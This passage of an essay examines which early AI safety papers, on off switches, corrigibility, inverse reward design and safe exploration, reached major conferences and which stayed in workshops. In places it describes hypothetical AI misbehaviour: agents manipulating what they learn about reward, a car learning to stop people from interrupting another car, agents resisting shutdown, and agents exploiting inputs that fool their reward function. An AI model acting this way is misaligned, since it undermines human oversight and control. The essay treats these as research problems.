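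In all four models, a person has a fixed true reward and the machine has imperfect evidence about it. The researchers specified everything else, including how the evidence could go wrong. In the three 2017 papers, they also knew the true reward in every simulation, so they could compare what the robot did with what it should have done.

Models like these are easier to review than broad arguments about advanced AI. A referee who doubts that machines will ever be dangerous can still check a proof about a robot that receives noisy orders. But the results are about systems very different from the ones that worried the researchers. None of the four papers tested its method on a physical robot or a real-life task.

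### Workshop papers on similar problems

Several ideas close to those in the four papers appeared in workshops. These are smaller meetings, often alongside a conference, where researchers can present early or speculative work. If reviewers at the big conferences preferred small, solvable models, we would expect the workshop papers to be less formal or less finished.

Corrigibility fits this expectation. In a 2015 workshop paper, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to design an agent that lets people switch it off without otherwise changing its behavior. None of the several proposals they examined did everything they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then turned a related question into the off-switch game, which they could solve. Their paper was available as a preprint in November 2016 and appeared in a workshop before it reached IJCAI's main track.

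Taylor's 2016 workshop paper on quantilisers already had a precise definition and a guarantee, so a lack of mathematics can't explain why it was in a workshop. Riedl and Harrison's paper, also from a 2016 workshop, proposed using stories as a source of data for teaching machines values, and had less theory behind it.

Both ideas appeared at IJCAI a year later in the corrupted-reward paper. Reviewers at a general conference were therefore willing to accept both subjects, at least within a broader theoretical framework.

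The obedience paper also grew out of workshop research. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, lists a poster by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, "Should Robots Have Off Switches?" The poster examined some bad effects of giving a robot an incentive to comply in the off-switch game. The NIPS workshop was in December 2016, and IJCAI papers were due in February 2017.

IJCAI's rules allowed researchers to submit work they had already presented at a workshop, provided the workshop had a limited audience and no published proceedings. Work that had already appeared in formal proceedings was not eligible.

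Researchers could also choose a specialist conference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) gives a method for calculating the robot's best action under any assumptions about its beliefs and the person's irrationality. It appeared at the conference on Artificial General Intelligence, which met in Melbourne and ended the day before IJCAI began there. Everitt, one of the paper's five authors, thus had papers at both a specialist and a general conference in the same month. It is not public whether he and his co-authors had first sent the off-switch paper to a general conference.

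### Other safety papers at NIPS

Krakovna, who co-wrote the corrupted-reward paper, listed six NIPS 2016 papers relevant to long-term safety. Two were in the main conference and four in workshops.

One of the two main-conference papers presented the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game. The other, Turchetta and colleagues' paper on safe exploration, showed how an agent can explore an unfamiliar environment without getting into a situation it cannot reverse, such as being stuck in a ditch. An agent can get into such situations even when it knows exactly what it is supposed to achieve.

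Besides the poster on off switches, the workshop papers were:

- a method by Finn and colleagues for learning reward functions from limited human feedback
- a paper by Armstrong and Leike on agents that learn a reward while trying to maximise it, and so may have a reason to manipulate what they learn
- a method by Lipton and colleagues for agents that forget past disasters and then repeat them, which gives an agent an "intrinsic fear" of states that are likely to lead to one

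Krakovna noted that most of the six involved inverse reinforcement learning and hoped for more variety the following year. In her report on NIPS 2017 for the Future of Life Institute, she described near-term safety work as mainstream and long-term safety work as slowly becoming so. She discussed four conference papers, including one on inverse reward design and one on learning from human preferences.

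The third, by Amin and colleagues, was on repeated inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the owner of the yard gives her robot a different job each day. She tells it part of the reward for each job, such as reaching the gate, but not the part that never changes, such as her dislike of trampled flowers. The robot has to infer the unchanging part from a series of jobs. Amin and colleagues proved that the total number of mistakes the robot will make is limited if it can choose the jobs; there is no such limit otherwise. Krakovna pointed out that jobs chosen by the robot might be harder for people to interpret.

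The remaining paper, by El Mhamdi and colleagues, was about interrupting groups of agents. For example, if two self-driving cars are on a narrow road and a passenger stops the one in front, the one behind has to stop too. The second car may therefore learn to prevent people from stopping the first, even if it would not resist being stopped itself.

At the NIPS 2017 workshop on aligned AI, Ian Goodfellow raised an objection that matters for inverse reward design. He argued that an advanced agent might accidentally seek out adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a learning system to make a mistake, because an input that fools its reward function can look extremely valuable. Uncertainty would not necessarily protect the agent, since such an input can make it very confident in the wrong answer. Inverse reward design relies on the robot noticing when it is uncertain, but the paper's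 published NIPS reviews don't mention this problem.

In another talk at the workshop, Gillian Hadfield compared machine objectives to contracts. People who write a contract can't foresee every situation or define every term precisely, and the parties may exploit the gaps. Krakovna thought specifying a machine's objective was even harder, because people who sign a contract at least share some common sense.

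Sorting these papers by problem does not separate the conferences from the workshops.

| Problem | At conferences | In workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Learning or using an uncertain objective | The four lesser-known papers, the cooperative game, human preferences, repeated inverse reinforcement learning | Values from stories, limited feedback, manipulation of reward learning |
| Switching off or interrupting an agent | The off-switch game, safely interruptible agents, interruption of groups | Corrigibility, the poster on off switches |
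| Exploring without disaster | Safe exploration | Intrinsic fear |
| Limiting optimisation | Part of the corrupted-reward paper | Quantilisers |

Uncertain objectives were the most common subject at the conferences and were also common in the workshops. Each of the other problems appeared in both.

### Why these problems and not others

Reviewers may have preferred certain problems. All three reviewers of inverse reward design liked the problem more than the details, which is consistent with this. But general conferences also accepted papers on interruption and safe exploration, so reviewers cannot have been interested only in uncertain objectives. If they had a preference, it was more likely for questions that someone had already turned into a model with a clear answer. The organisers may also have mattered, because two of the four papers appeared in a track that had specifically asked for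 work on the risks of autonomy.

Researchers may also have mainly submitted papers on these problems. Five people wrote four of the conference papers, all about robots that are uncertain what a person wants. Milli and three colleagues at Berkeley wrote the obedience paper, and all four worked on inverse reward design with Pieter Abbeel. The same group without Milli wrote the off-switch game and the cooperative game. If they had spent those two years on safe exploration, the list of accepted papers would look very different, even with the same reviewers.

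The corrupted-reward paper came from a separate group, listed as Everitt and three colleagues in the proceedings, with Marcus Hutter added in the longer version. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman were another group. The four papers therefore represent about three research programmes, and two of them are especially weak as independent evidence of reviewers' tastes.

Some workshop authors may never have wanted a conference publication. Corrigibility and quantilisers came mainly from MIRI, an independent institute where a conference paper may matter less to a career than at a university. This explanation is less convincing for Riedl and Harrison, who were university researchers. It does not fit the off-switch game or the obedience research at all, whose authors took them from workshops to IJCAI within a year.

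Uncertain objectives were probably so common mainly because authors chose to write about them. This explanation assumes nothing about reviewers' preferences, and it fits the fact that uncertain objectives were also common in workshops. But the evidence is too weak to rule out the other explanations, partly because nobody outside the conferences knows which papers they rejected.

Suppose reviewers had no preference among safety problems and accepted each paper with a probability of 26 percent, the rate for IJCAI's regular track in 2017. If researchers submitted ten papers on uncertain objectives and two on corrigibility, the conference would accept two or three of the ten on average, and would have a 55 percent chance of accepting neither paper on corrigibility. If it accepted neither, the published record would look the same as if reviewers disliked corrigibility or nobody had submitted a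 paper on it.

Krakovna's lists don't solve this problem, because they contain only papers that a conference or workshop had accepted and that she considered relevant to long-term safety. The increase from two main-conference papers in 2016 to four in 2017 may reflect growing acceptance, more submissions or chance.

The conferences' submission records would help distinguish between these explanations, especially if they listed the topics of rejected papers. But IJCAI promised to keep every submission confidential until its publication date, which rejected papers never receive.
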